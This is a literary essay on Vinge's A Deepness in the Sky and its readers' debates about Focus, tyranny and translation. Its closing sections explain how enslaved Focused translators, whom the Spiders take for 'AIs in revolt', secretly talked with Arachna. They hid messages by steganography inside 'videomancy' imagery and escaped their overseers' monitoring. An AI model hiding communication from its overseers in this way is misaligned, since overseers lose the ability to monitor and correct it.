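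Focused people also lose affection for others. Muir's example is a Focused mother who would let her child starve while she worked on a program. Ali Lin is similar, and his daughter Qiwi can reach him only with a perfectly timed remark about gardening. When a disaster destroys the park he has built and threatens everyone in it, he starts thinking about a new kind of garden. Muir took this as flexibility, but Nickerson took it as the reverse, since a man about to die could see only a gardening problem. Both are right, because Ali adapts brilliantly within his specialty but has no judgement outside it.

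It is therefore hard to Focus someone for work that depends on breadth or on handling people. The great exception is Anne Reynolt, the director of the Focused, who manages people superbly although she is Focused herself. Emergent technicians evidently cannot produce another like her at will. Ezr notices her at the banquet, before any of the Qeng Ho have heard of Focus. Her hosts have seated no guest beside her, and her eyes move up and down the tables although "she might as well have been alone".

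Jo Walton notes that Vinge never takes the reader inside a Focused mind, and that readers see Trixia from outside, mostly through Ezr, who loves her. When Trixia seems content, she may be content, or there may be very little left in her that could object. Ezr cannot tell which, and he doesn't realize that she is in contact with the Spiders and has plans of her own.

### Autism, stroke and hyperfocus

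Several readers have likened Focus to a medical condition. EdLincoln compared the Focused to autistic savants, people with autism who have an extraordinary skill in one narrow area. A commenter on Walton's essay, who had seen both stroke and autism in loved ones, read Focus as "a visceral take" on the two conditions. Others might think of hyperfocus, often associated with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), in which a person is so absorbed for long spells that he misses meals and doesn't hear his name. Vinge invites such comparisons with a line near the end of the novel, quoted by Thomas Womack, that describes a Focused person as still human and "not too different from certain rare types that have always existed".

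The Focused resemble autistic people in their narrow interests and their difficulty with other people, but in little else. Autism begins in early development, so there is no earlier, non-autistic adult for a cure to bring back. Most autistic people have no savant skill, and many are deeply attached to their families. Reading the Focused as a portrait of autism would suggest that autistic people are damaged versions of somebody else, which is false and rather insulting.

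Stroke is closer in that it strikes an adult who already has a history and a family, and it can destroy one ability while sparing a related one. But a stroke doesn't make anybody better at translation. Hyperfocus does sometimes help with work, though it ends by itself and usually settles on something the person already finds interesting. None of the three conditions involves a technician who chooses the interest and keeps it in place.

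The comparison with illness best fits the relatives' experience. Ezr and Qiwi sit with someone who looks and sounds the same but no longer cares that they are there. People whose partner or parent has had a brain injury often describe much the same thing. Vinge tells the story from the visitors' side, which may be why the commenter who thought of stroke had been a visitor too.

### Beyond human ability, or up to its limit?

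Muir began the 1999 discussion by claiming that a Focused amateur would soon be able to challenge Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov at chess, and that a Focused Kasparov would become "something transcendant". Zbaraschuk replied that Focus lets people use all of their ability but not exceed it, so they become very good but not superhuman.

Muir largely agreed, but he thought "superhuman" still fit some cases. He imagined a Focused guard who watches a bank of screens with perfect concentration for sixteen hours a day, every day for a year. He also recalled that Pham finds the Focused's attention to detail inhuman when he first sees it. Matthew Hunter was less impressed. He thought the guard would catch every smuggled penknife but lose to anyone with a little creativity who understood his limitations.

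The most useful answer came from Mary Kuhner, a strong tournament chess player in the 1980s, who considered which parts of the game Focus would improve. Most games at the highest level are draws, and the rest are often lost through a mistake by a tired or distracted player, so Focus would save a master many defeats. It would also help with memorising openings and studying old games. Kuhner had given chess about ten hours a week, and she thought five or six hours a day would have made her better if it hadn't driven her mad. But a Focused player might think too long about one move and run out of time, and obsession is bad for the player's health and therefore for their chess. Focus also would not supply aptitude. Kuhner was good at chess and its Japanese relative, shogi, but bad at go, and she knew plenty of people who had given the games the same attention and were good at go but bad at the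 other two.

She estimated that Focus could turn a player like her into a master and any grandmaster into a contender for the world title, so a Focused amateur would still lose to Kasparov.

Trixia's story is consistent with this. The line about "rare types that have always existed" supports Zbaraschuk, and nothing in the story requires a mental faculty that other linguists lack. But a Focused linguist on the schedule of Muir's guard would work 5,840 hours a year, more than three times the roughly 1,800 hours of an ordinary full-time job, and would do so year after year without lapses of attention. So a Focused person probably does not exceed human ability at any moment, but over a decade or two can produce a body of work that no free person would complete.

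### When Focus goes wrong

The most dramatic failure is the runaway, in which the infection escapes the technicians' control. Zbaraschuk thought that runaways start partly in the work, when Focused people go off on different tangents and quarrel over the meaning of whatever they are Focused on. If so, the virus drives the obsession, but an obsession that gets out of control also activates the virus. Muir's remedy was to let the Focused communicate with each other less. This would hamper their work, because they do much of their best work in teams.

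A Focused specialist can also follow a wrong line of research, which is less dangerous but harder to notice. An ordinary scientist who is getting nowhere becomes discouraged, talks to somebody from another department and perhaps gives up. Focus removes that discouragement along with other distractions. Kuhner, who reviewed applications for research grants, added that obsession brings a wonderful feeling of certainty, and she expected Focus to remove any remaining doubts. An unFocused manager then has to decide which line of research to stop, but Nickerson pointed out that the manager has no direct access to the specialists' insights. She suspected that the Emergents had made such a mistake and released the wrong captured physicist from Focus.

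Some of the harm probably comes from the Emergents' carelessness rather than the method itself. They place little value on the Focused, and Wim Lewis argued that a society that valued them more could make reversal safer than the Emergents ever tried to make it. Muir thought poor hygiene and runaways could also be corrected, much as unsafe machines were not essential to steam power. But he conceded that the Emergents had not used Focus long enough to learn its long-term effects.

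### Trixia's release

Focus can be reversed, but the process can cause memory loss, personality changes or death. Even readers who had just finished the book disagreed about how well it works. Muir remembered Ali Lin as relatively intact and still able to work, but Hunter thought he could no longer work. Nobody in the discussion had figures for the others Reynolt released.

After the Emergent rulers fall, Reynolt, by then free herself, releases others from Focus. According to Laura Burchard, Reynolt has become much better at it by the time she treats Trixia. Trixia therefore has about the best chance anyone could have, but she still doesn't fully recover. Hunter quotes Reynolt's explanation: "The structures are so deep." Removing them would take away the knowledge Trixia has gained and probably her inborn talent for languages.

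Trixia wants to remain partly Focused and go on studying the Spiders. She can look after herself and form relationships again, but she forms them with Spiders. She does not love Ezr, who has waited for her through the whole occupation.

Muir saw no great harm in this, because Trixia seems happy and is no worse off than many people who love their jobs too much. In his view, she had not loved Ezr before either. He dismisses her feelings for Ezr too quickly. In the opening chapter she turns aside his proposals, but she also teases him, trusts him with her fears and kisses him tenderly, and all of that has gone. Nickerson objected that the earlier Trixia, who could hardly bear the Emergents' paintings, would have recoiled from such a future. She also suggested that Trixia might not want to come back because she would have to face decades of losses and changes at once, when most people adjust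 to them gradually, and because the Spiders' world is the only one in which she has been living.

Trixia's wish to continue doesn't settle the matter, because Focus made her the person she is now, and that wish is just what a technician would have aimed for. But overruling her isn't clearly better. She had a gift for languages, and valued it, long before she was infected, and a complete reversal would take it away along with most of what she has done with her life since. Partial release would let her remain a linguist, but it would not bring back the woman who might one day have said yes to Ezr, and Reynolt has no way to restore both.

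## Tomas Nau's fleet: who gains from Focus and how a few rule many

Trixia's cell is a small part of a large organisation. After the ambush, Tomas Nau has two damaged fleets, several decades to wait and many people with reason to hate him. One other Podmaster, Ritser Brughel, helps him. In the 1999 discussion that Muir started, Laura Burchard put the number of Focused people at two thousand.

*Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky* introduces Brughel before readers know what he is. He sits at one of the lesser tables at the banquet and talks cheerfully about getting hold of a civilisation before it has rebuilt its technology. Ezr sees no marks of rank on anyone and assumes Brughel is junior like himself. Brughel mostly ignores Ezr and talks to an old braggart called Pham Trinli. He and Trinli are two of the most dangerous people in the room, and both are pretending to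 be unimportant.

Ezr later points out to Trixia that the servers did not look like downtrodden serfs. She agrees that they seemed more like employees and guesses the victims are somewhere else.

### The division of labour

The Followers are ordinary Emergents who rank between the Podmasters and the Focused. Tony Zbaraschuk compared them to feudal vassals. Some, such as Trud Silipan, are technicians. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Jo Walton describes Silipan and another Emergent, Jau Xin, as people just trying to live their lives.

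In rough outline, Nau decides what he wants to know or have built, and Anne Reynolt, the director of the Focused, turns his wish into tasks narrow enough for specialists. The specialists work in teams and through computers, which do the calculating and store the results. Technicians adjust anyone whose obsession is drifting or getting out of hand. The answer then goes to Nau, who doesn't need to understand how anyone reached it. Damien Neil thought Vinge had found a believable way to get the computers of television science fiction, which simply do what people ask. Nau's system can do this because it includes Focused people as well as computers.

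By most measures the system is wasteful. Lydia Nickerson asked whether an automatic drinks tray that makes a few errors is cheaper than one a Focused person controls. Zbaraschuk replied that of course it is, but the Focused person's tray gives the Podmaster better service, and the Podmaster doesn't care that the Focused have no drinks trays at all.

Walton notes in *A Finite Future* that the two expeditions at the OnOff star have only what they brought with them, less whatever they lost in the fighting, so no replacement linguists are coming. Nickerson assumed that the Emergents have too many people and too few resources, and so can replace anyone who wears out. That may be true on their three home planets, but it is false at the OnOff star. Nau nevertheless still judges losses the way he learned to at home. Wim Lewis noticed that Nau regards Brughel's habits, which use up Focused people,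 as wasteful, but not excessively so.

Nau also has no substitute for breadth. He needs people who are not Focused to notice when a translation bears on an engineering problem or when a team is answering the wrong question. Many of these people are Qeng Ho captives.

### Why the Focused rarely manage, and why Anne Reynolt does

A manager has to care about several things at once, which Focus prevents. Mary Kuhner realised that she did not want to manage a group of Focused people when her university laboratory brought down the computers it ran for the whole department. Scientists came out of their rooms to say that the machines had to work now. They were upset because stopping was painful, not because they were worried about deadlines.

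Muir thought a sensible manager could cope. He imagined a Focused planner whose goal is to feed the poor of Calcutta. The planner proposes throwing out the government of India, and the manager says no. The planner then suggests shipping a couple of million people to New Zealand, and later something involving half the babies. Eventually he proposes better rice and small loans for garden plots, and the manager tells him to work on that. Muir meant this to be reassuring, but the planner contributes only persistence and expertise. Everything that makes the final plan tolerable comes from the manager, who must know a little about politics, money and ethics and be willing to keep saying no.

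Reynolt is Focused herself and manages superbly, perhaps partly because her kind of management is unusually impersonal. Andrew Plotkin thought charismatic leadership would be much harder to Focus than simply assigning people to work. The Focused have no morale to keep up and no careers to worry about, so their director doesn't need to be liked.

Reynolt's past probably explains the rest. The Emergents get their best results from people who were already good at the work, and she had led a resistance movement. She tells Pham that she and her people fought the Emergents for fifteen years, about a century before the Xevalle clique, a Podmaster faction she never belonged to. Muir connected her war with the conquest of Frenk, one of the Emergents' three worlds. According to Burchard, the victors meant to make her a personal slave until Alan Nau, Tomas's uncle, wondered whether they could Focus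 her at a higher level.

Reynolt must have been very good at putting scarce people where they were most useful, since she kept a rebellion going for that long against a stronger enemy. The technicians kept that ability and removed her reasons for using it. This would also explain why the Emergents have only one Reynolt. They would need to capture another leader of her quality alive and be as lucky with the tuning.

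Nau's position depends on Reynolt. Muir observed that the Podmasters seem to have no ranks among themselves, and that Brughel defers to Nau because Nau is cleverer and controls Reynolt. But her obedience has a drawback. At one point she rightly advises Nau to shut Pham down, and when he refuses, she shrugs, untroubled. A free security chief might have argued or gone behind his back.

After the revolt she comes out of Focus relatively intact, and her years as director make her the obvious person to release the others. She then sets out with Pham to free the Emergent worlds. By Muir's chronology, she will arrive more than two and a half centuries after losing her war there.

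### How many people can a society Focus?

The Focused are so productive that it seems odd that the Emergents don't Focus nearly everybody. Muir recalled a suggestion in the novel that they have found a balance between too few Focused and too many, along with a phrase about "the death of details". Readers mostly have to infer why there should be a limit.

The Focused cannot look after themselves, but this probably isn't what limits how many there can be. If one ordinary person can care for *k* Focused people, the Focused can make up to *k*/(*k* + 1) of the adult population, or three quarters when *k* is three and ten elevenths when *k* is ten.

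Education is a tighter constraint, because specialists have to grow up free before they are Focused. Matthew Hunter expected very few people to go into science if success meant being Focused.

Someone also has to put the specialists' answers together. Zbaraschuk pointed out that new ideas often come from mixing fields, and asked where they would come from if most of the brightest people were each obsessed with one. Ten specialties form 45 pairs that might bear on each other, and a hundred form 4,950. Each additional specialist therefore increases the number of connections to look for while reducing the number of people who could notice them.

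There is no reason to think the Emergents have found the best number of people to Focus. Muir thought the Podmasters' first priority was to stay in power, and such a ruler might Focus an able person he would do better to leave free.

### Whose intelligence does Focus amplify?

Focus improves Trixia's translations, but it doesn't obviously benefit her. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) supported his view that intelligence amplification (IA) would be easier than AI with two conjectural precedents from biology. One was the idea that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals, and the other was Lynn Margulis's argument that mutually beneficial partnerships between organisms have driven much of evolution.

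Most of the projects he proposed were modest:

- Some search problems resemble looking for the highest point in a landscape with too many dimensions to picture. Programs could display them so that a person's intuition could guide the machine.
- Artists could work more closely with graphics software.
- Chess tournaments could admit teams of one human and one computer, which might play better than either.
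- Programs that help people make decisions could take guidance from the user as well as giving it. Vinge thought that existing ones were too much like oracles.

Vinge also considered wiring computers to the nervous system. Even a connection of 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who would otherwise have to choose words from menus. A connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second, if surgeons could place the electrodes precisely enough.

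Like Vinge, the Emergents start from a brain that already works, but the resemblance weakens after that. In the kind of chess team Vinge wanted, the human player wants to win, does some of the thinking and gets the prize. Under Focus, Trixia does the thinking, while Nau chooses the aim and gets the result.

Vinge defines IA broadly, as any better access to information, and by that definition Focus amplifies Nau. Captain Park describes him to the Qeng Ho committee as bright, technically rather weak, and a deep student of strategy. Focus gives him linguists and physicists to do work he could never have done himself. It does less for his judgement. Nau has the kind of oracle that Vinge complained about, since he can reject a translation he dislikes but cannot tell whether it is wrong.

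Focus makes Trixia a more skilled linguist but takes away her control over how her skill is used. A free linguist can publish her work, teach it to someone else, or refuse to help a man who is planning a war. Trixia translates all day, which satisfies a desire that a technician made dominant in her. A defender of the Emergents might say that she therefore benefits too, but the Podmasters give up nothing to satisfy that desire, and doing so gives them no reason to consider anything else she might have wanted.

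The same difference appears in teamwork. People using the networks Vinge proposed would set their egos aside for a meeting and then presumably go home, while the Focused never get theirs back. Margulis's partnerships benefit both organisms, but the Emergents' arrangement begins with a parasite and in some ways remains parasitic.

Vinge feared a sinister elite because humans habitually treat competition as deadly. He thought much of this deadliness might be unnecessary in the modern world, where losers learn the winners' tricks and join the winners' enterprises. He was presumably thinking of companies. In the novel, Reynolt works for the Emergents after losing to them, but only because they Focused her.

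In his Accelerating Change lecture, Vinge (2005) said he still found IA attractive because it might let researchers keep up with events as technical progress accelerated, and let large numbers of thoughtful people give advice. He wanted its benefits spread widely because, he argued, humanity as a whole is already a source of greater-than-human wisdom. By this standard, Focus is about the worst form IA could take, because it concentrates the benefits in a tiny caste and everyone who is Focused stops contributing to that wisdom.

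The 1993 essay also describes the best future Vinge could hope for, in which superhuman minds might treat unaltered people kindly, perhaps even giving them "the appearance of being masters of godlike slaves". Nau's slaves are not godlike, but he does not consider how he would tell whether he is their master or only appears to be.

### Ruling the people who are not Focused

The Focused need no persuasion, but Nau also has to control the Followers and the free Qeng Ho. Rulers have always had this difficulty. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked how a tyrant could get enough eyes to spy on his subjects unless they lent him their own. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for some sixteen million citizens in 1989, and still needed even more informers than that. Such people can take bribes, get bored, feel sorry for someone or lose faith in the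 government.

Nau's watchers are Focused. Once the Emergents adopt the localizers, millions of sensors report on the habitat, and analysts who never get bored review the data. Nobody can bribe these analysts, because they want only to continue their work. Nau can therefore run far more surveillance than any previous tyrant without having to trust the people who carry it out. However, they look only for what they have been told to look for, so Nau has to think of it first.

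He can also threaten people with Focus itself. Executing a rebel loses a worker and may create a martyr, whereas Focusing her gives the Podmaster a specialist, and her friends can watch her work contentedly for the man she tried to overthrow. Punishment usually costs the state money, but Focus can make it profitable, which gives the rulers an incentive to find skilled people guilty. The threat is weaker against the many Qeng Ho who clear the virus from their bodies, which may be one reason Nau also needs other methods.

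The people Nau has already Focused serve as hostages. They would soon die if nobody fed them, and the Podmasters decide who feeds them. Ezr can hardly rebel without thinking about what might happen to Trixia.

Suspended animation also helps Nau rule. The Qeng Ho have always slept through long voyages and taken turns to stand watch, but Nau now controls the rota. Suppose, for illustration, that each person is awake for a random quarter of the time. Two conspirators would be awake together one sixteenth of the time, and five about one thousandth of the time, or less than a fortnight in the 35 years for which the star shines. Anyone who wakes after a long sleep also depends on other people's accounts of what happened in the meantime.

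### Qiwi Lisolet

None of this would be enough to control Qiwi. At fourteen she distrusts the Emergents more than almost anyone. The day after the banquet she tells Ezr that, for all their generous talk, they will "slit our throats". She has watched the recordings repeatedly and compared gossip with half the fleet. She has also worked out that Captain Park expected company, because he brought few landers and a great many weapons. Her mother, deputy captain Kira Pen Lisolet, wants to attack first.

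After the ambush, Qiwi's mother is dead and her father thinks only of his gardens. Qiwi spent much of her childhood awake between the stars with only a few adults around, so she has hardly anyone left. Nau presents himself as her protector. He is responsible for her mother's death and lies to her about it, but she is clever enough to work out the truth more than once. Each time, Nau has the discovery erased from her memory, and she trusts him again.

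According to Burchard, Nau considered Focusing Qiwi but decided it was more of a thrill to have her trust him of her own will. He also had a practical reason not to Focus her, since she can switch from soldier to trader to bonsai artist within a few seconds and Focus would have limited her to one of these roles.

stoutfellow (2005), in *Vernor Vinge*, a blog post about treachery in Vinge's fiction, distinguishes deception from subversion. A deceiver persuades someone that he is a friend in order to take advantage of her. A subverter takes control of what belongs to somebody else, usually without the owner's knowledge, and the post treats Focus as a horrifying example. It describes Nau's treatment of Qiwi as a mixture of the two.

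The combination is much stronger than either method alone. A single failure ends an ordinary liar's deception, but Nau can find out which clue gave him away, repair his story and start again with a listener who no longer remembers what she discovered. He must still catch her each time before she acts on what she knows or tells anyone else. He cannot solve the problem permanently, because she keeps finding him out through the same intelligence that makes her useful to him.

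### What trade does to the fleet

The Qeng Ho keep trading in captivity. Trixia noticed at the banquet that the word "trade" did not come easily to her hosts, and Park tells his committee that Nau puts "not the faintest value on return business". The Libertarian Futurist Society's appreciation *Interstellar travel, mercantile networks, bureaucracy and decentralization* (2020) points out that this is the worst thing a Qeng Ho trader can say about anyone.

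The description is also precise. Suppose each honest deal earns a trader 1, while cheating earns him 10 but ends his dealings with the customer. If he expects twenty more deals after this one, honesty earns him 21 in total, so he has no reason to cheat. If he gives future deals no weight, he will cheat whenever it pays more than 1. So Park expects Nau to commit a great treachery for even a small profit.

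The two peoples around the OnOff star are stuck there together, so for decades they trade with the same partners. Walton describes the characters "selling rocks to each other and getting rich". They can gain from trade even when nothing new arrives from outside, because people value the same things differently. Someone about to sleep for several years has little use for a good meal ticket, so they can trade it to someone just waking up who may want it badly.

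The market also creates relationships outside the Podmasters' chain of command. A technician who owes a Qeng Ho trader a favour has a reason to want that trader awake, healthy and unFocused, whatever his orders are. Nau tolerates limited trade because the fleet works better with it, and over the years ordinary Emergents come to depend on people their rulers regard as captives.

Violence, not trade, overthrows Nau. Trade mainly affects the Followers, who have spent years doing business with the Qeng Ho by the time of the revolt. That probably makes it easier for the two groups to live together afterwards. Trade does not reach the Focused, who own nothing and want nothing that anyone could sell them.

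### The argument over its politics

Readers disagree about what kind of government Vinge was describing. In the comments on *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, someone signing as Henry Farrell liked the book but complained of "preachy libertarian politics". He objected most to the repeated suggestion that redistributive liberalism inevitably ends in a society like Nau's. Del agreed. Del thought Vinge had perfectly described an aristocracy that lives in luxury on other people's work, and that calling this system "collective" made the story less convincing. Del could not believe in Nau as a character when he seemed to sincerely think he was serving a society of equals.

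Vinge spoke openly about his politics when he accepted the Prometheus Award for the novel in 2000, in a speech that LFS quotes. He thought it important for people to consider libertarian ideas and anarcho-capitalism, which would leave the work of the state to private agreements and firms. He expected both to do best in a peaceful, prosperous economy. He also imagined explaining democracy to a Norman lord in the year 1000, who might listen to the end and then reply that his voters would simply kill him and put another man on his hill. Vinge hoped that stories like his would help make strange political ideas thinkable. LFS blames collectivism and "statism", among other things, for the collapse of advanced societies in the novel, so his admirers at LFS see much the same message that annoyed Farrell.

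Farrell is right about the Emergents' vocabulary, but their history does not support the rest of his reading. They recover from a dark age, turn a plague into a tool and conquer a neighbouring planet, but their history includes no welfare state that grows into a tyranny. Muir connected their name with "the Emergency", and governments across the political spectrum have taken emergency powers and kept them.

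A commenter signing as Bradford DeLong said libertarian preaching usually gave him hives, but he had not noticed any this time. He found villains very like Nau and Brughel in the twentieth century. Another commenter thought first of fascism, and then of Eastern Europe, where rulers praised the collective while keeping country retreats with permanent servants. The Eastern European comparison is a good answer to Del, because Nau's speeches about equality are no stranger than those rulers' speeches, and some of them probably believed what they said.

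The comparison also fits his use of specialists. Stalin's police put arrested engineers to work in prison design offices. Andrei Tupolev designed a bomber in one, and Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, worked under him. Ezr's rule that technical people don't make good slaves therefore has exceptions, though Stalin still had to offer his prisoners better food and some hope of release. The comparison fails on the size of the following. Twentieth-century dictators needed millions of active supporters, but Nau can replace most of them with people who have no opinion of him.

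Raskos thought the Emergents sounded like modern managers, and their society like the world MBAs would build if anyone let them. Gorbag read Focus as a satire on the West, which gives scientists unlimited access to what they most want to study and takes their "soul" in return, and guessed that Vinge had watched his students turn into corporate drones. LFS also describes the conflict as between two styles of business management, and calls the Emergents' style a corporate and bureaucratic hierarchy.

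Of the three readings, this one best describes daily life in the fleet. People who understand the work take instructions from people who don't, and the rulers count specialists as a cost. But it leaves out the violence of Focus. An ordinary employee can resign, and her manager can't alter her brain so that she no longer wants to.

Vinge gives the Qeng Ho a good many faults, even if he meant them as an advertisement for free trade. Their wealth passes down through families. Ezr's relatives own about a third of the expedition, Qiwi's mother owns a fifth, and the committee consults a nineteen-year-old because two of the ships belong to his family. The committee also seriously considers a surprise attack on people who have just given its officers dinner. Trixia tells Ezr that his people are gougers and that their arrogance turned her world upside down. When he protests that they didn't force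 anyone, she agrees, and says this is why he should listen when she tells him the Emergents' arrogance is different in kind.

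## The Focused translators and the Spiders

Nau depends on Trixia and the other Focused translators to learn what the Spiders are saying to one another. Instruments can find a power station or pick up a radio signal, but they can't show which country is afraid of which, or whether a general means what she says. Nau uses the translators' reports to decide when to help Spider technology along and, finally, how to set off the war he wants. He sees the translators as a kind of appliance that turns alien speech into fluent human prose and has no opinion about either.

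The translators deliberately make the Spiders seem more familiar than they are. Trixia has also been in secret contact for years with Sherkaner Underhill and a few Spiders close to him. Readers call this contact the "counterlurk", because the humans' strategy was to lurk near the planet and listen. Vinge hides the contact from his readers much as Trixia hides it from Nau.

### The cosy Spiders

The novel's cosiest parts are the long stretches set on Arachna. The Spiders have names like Victory Lighthill, live in bright, airy rooms with nooks, and have a university at a place called Princeton. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Jo Walton compares them to dressed-up animals in a children's book. When the humans land, they find that a nook is a sinister chimney with a lair at the top, the stairs are ladders, and the bright rooms are dark. The Spiders are squat creatures with maws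 and eating-hands.

Some readers had complained about the cosiness. Peterson (1999), in *Deepness in the Sky comments*, a Usenet discussion, found the Spiders a bit too human for his taste, and a commenter on Walton's essay was bothered by the place name Princeton. Both had noticed a real human slant but attributed it to Vinge, when within the story it comes from Trixia. Andrew Plotkin told Peterson that the Spider chapters are all her translation and that the slant is deliberate. Walton, who joined the same discussion, had realised this when Ezr sees a sheet of paper with the opening lines of the first Spider chapter on it, which shows that readers have been getting the same kind of report as Nau.

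These reports contain details that no eavesdropper could have picked up. In one scene, Underhill is desperate to find his kidnapped children. His wife, General Victory Smith, lays an arm across his shoulders and tells him, in a soft, stern voice, that he can only do so much. Someone listening by radio could not have known about the gesture. If Trixia wrote this, either she made it up or somebody on Arachna was telling her things, and a reader who wondered which would have been close to the secret.

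Her slant is not exactly lying. Translators of human languages often replace something foreign with its nearest familiar equivalent, which scholars call domestication. A Spider at the top of its chimney presumably feels much as a person does in a nook, so "nook" conveys the feeling even though it misdescribes the architecture. Trixia also uses "plaid" for a colour that the Spiders see. Muir took her handling of it as a sign that she knew a good deal about Spider physiology. If so, she also knew what their homes would look like to a human, and chose to make them sound pleasant.

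She could do this safely because Nau had no way to check it. His instruments might have exposed a false report about a missile base, but no instrument could measure whether a home was cosy. The tone still affected the humans in orbit. In *A Finite Future*, Walton notes that they come to identify with the Spiders, the people Nau is planning to kill.

Plotkin and Walton disagreed about how much the slant had concealed. He thought that, apart from their bodies and claustrophobic buildings, the Spiders felt no more alien once the humans dealt with them directly. She found them creepy, especially when one of them makes a speech and the humans see the speaker's smile without a translator to call it a smile. Plotkin's reading is kinder to Trixia, because it would mean that she misrepresented the Spiders' physical world but conveyed their minds accurately.

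### The ten-second delay

Ezr tells Trixia that she is not a machine, but she goes on typing. He waits several seconds, sighs and moves back to the doorway. Ten or fifteen seconds after he spoke, she looks up in surprise and asks, "Really? I'm not a machine?"

A commenter on *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know* worked out from the timing that the surprise came from somebody on the planet who thought he was using an automatic translator. Vinge has already established that the human habitat is about five light-seconds (1.5 million kilometres) from Arachna, so a radio message takes five seconds each way. If Trixia passed on Ezr's remark at once, the reply could not have reached her in under ten seconds. A reply after ten to fifteen seconds leaves the listener up to five seconds to take in the news and respond. Ezr took Trixia's typing for indifference, but she may have been sending his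 words to Arachna.

The delay alone is weak evidence, because the Focused respond slowly, if at all, to anything outside their specialty. Ezr could have tested it by timing many of her answers. If the slowness were her own, some answers would take four seconds and others forty, but a reply from Arachna could never take less than ten. The surprise is harder to attribute to Trixia, who grew up as a human among humans and could hardly be startled by the news.

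Her use of "I" is still odd. A Spider who had just heard the news would presumably ask, "You're not a machine?" Trixia may have changed the pronoun so that the question made sense to Ezr. Or some of the surprise may be hers after all. In the discussion Muir started, David Jones noticed that the translators tended to blur the boundary between themselves and the Spiders they were translating.

Wim Lewis found a second clue of the same kind, which he had first taken for slightly sloppy writing. At one point the translators complain about the lag to Arachna. A lag bothers only people who ask a question and have to wait for the answer. Someone who only listens to broadcasts has no reason to notice it, because everything arrives in order and equally late.

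### How they talked

In *Explain the ending of Deepness*, Hal Finney (2002), a programmer who had worked on the encryption software PGP, asked a mailing list how it was technically possible for Underhill to confirm that humans existed, reach the Focused and apparently take control of them, all without their overseers noticing. He was disappointed that Vinge never goes back to explain.

The Spiders had reasons to be suspicious. Matthew Hunter remembered that Underhill spots an exhaust in the sky on his first excursion. Pri5c0 (2002), replying to Finney, recalled that Underhill's colleagues discover unexplained radio interference. Finney pointed to the kidnapping, when the humans secretly help break a code and the Spiders have what looks like one-in-a-million luck.

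Bradford DeLong, commenting on Walton's essay, thought the contact had begun before that lucky break. On his reading, when Smith tells her husband that he can only do so much, she is ordering him, as a general, not to use Trixia to find the children. If so, Underhill already knew about the humans before the code-breaking.

Underhill did not take control of anybody either. Pri5c0 remembered a passage near the end in which Trixia uses the communications link to make herself known to him. Plotkin also pointed to a line revealing that she *chose* to contact him. Hibbert (2002), in another reply to Finney, thought Underhill only communicated with the Focused and encouraged what they were already doing behind their owners' backs.

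Their cover was "videomancy", a disreputable video technique that other Spiders associate with fortune-telling. In his later years Underhill appears to waste his genius on it. The title of one of his papers, "Videomancy for High Payload Steganography", gives the cover away, as Christopher Davis noticed (page 414 of the hardback).

Steganography means hiding a message inside something innocent, so that nobody knows there is a message to look for. In Lewis's example, the writer of a chatty letter chooses an odd or even number of words for each sentence, and the reader turns the odds and evens into ones and zeros. Pictures can hold far more. Lewis describes videomancy as extremely detailed imagery in twelve channels, where human video uses three. If a picture had a million points and the sender altered only the least significant bit in each channel, it could carry twelve million bits, enough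 for the text of a long novel.

Ordinary encryption would have been much riskier. John Novak pointed out that Reynolt would have suspected a code if she had seen even one burst of traffic she could not interpret. Videomancy already had an explanation, and the humans did not understand Spider vision well enough to know what its pictures should look like.

(The work also changed Underhill. One reader had called his scattershot brilliance the opposite of Focus. Plotkin replied that for several years Underhill, too, has to concentrate on a single topic for the benefit of a tiny group.)

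How Trixia's messages got down to him is less clear, and Walton still wasn't sure in 2011. Lewis mentions that a separate group of the Focused monitored the Spiders' networks. If they could also send messages, Trixia wouldn't have needed help from any free person, but this is a guess.

### AIs in revolt

Underhill thought he was talking to an artificial intelligence. In *A Finite Future*, Walton writes that the Spiders "naturally believe that the Focused are AIs in revolt". When Lydia Nickerson recalled that Underhill had mistaken Trixia for a machine, Walton did not think "a machine" was really the right word. Underhill had in mind the computers of old science fiction, which have names and personalities and can fall in love.

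It was sensible to guess that his correspondent was a rebellious computer. She never tired, translated superbly, showed little interest in anything except Spiders, and secretly acted against her masters. The truth, that she was a Focused human, is much stranger. The Spiders also had no history of failed attempts at AI to make them doubt it was possible. A Qeng Ho engineer with the same transcripts would have correctly answered "human" immediately, but only because he believed AI was out of reach, not because of anything in Trixia's words.

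More transcripts would not have helped Underhill. If a Focused woman and an AI are equally likely to send each message, reading more messages does not change the odds between them. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The test assumes that the judge knows how people normally talk, but Underhill had never met a human, and the only ones he corresponded with were Focused. The useful evidence came from Ezr, who had known Trixia before her capture.

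Underhill's mistake did little harm, because he was wrong only about what Trixia was made of. He believed he was dealing with a captive mind that had its own wishes, so he treated her as an ally. The Emergents knew she was human but regarded her as equipment.

### Why her owners missed it

The simplest way for Nau to check the translations was to send someone to look, but that would have given away his hiding place. He could also have compared one translator with another. In the discussion Muir began, Nancy Lebovitz asked whether an answer deserves more confidence if several Focused specialists reached it independently. Hunter said it deserves no more than if the specialists were ordinary people, since the Focused can be just as wrong. Lebovitz then asked how likely several of them, kept apart, were to reach the same wrong answer.

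How much agreement between translators proves depends on how independent they are. If each of three translators gets a passage wrong one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong only once in a thousand. But Nau's translators worked as a team and shared a bias, so their agreement proved very little.

One of Walton's commenters, DaveL618, remembered Nau and his subordinates worrying repeatedly that the translators were getting too close to the Spiders. He recognised this as the gun on the mantelpiece that has to go off before the end of the play. But the Emergents could not easily act on this worry. Closeness to the Spiders was much of what made the translators good, so a technician who tuned it away would probably have ruined the translations, and Nau had nobody to replace the translators.

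Two of his senior people came closer to the truth. According to Novak, Brughel thinks at one point that he would take videomancy for a cover for steganography if he didn't know better, and he wrongly dismisses the idea. Reynolt becomes convinced that someone is interfering with the Focused. Pham, who is subverting the localizers, worries about how she could have guessed, since he has been careful to leave the processing by the Focused alone. Nickerson's explanation is that Reynolt had detected the counterlurk, and that Pham's plot unintentionally drew attention away from it. The plot gave her a real conspirator to suspect, so she had little reason to look for another.

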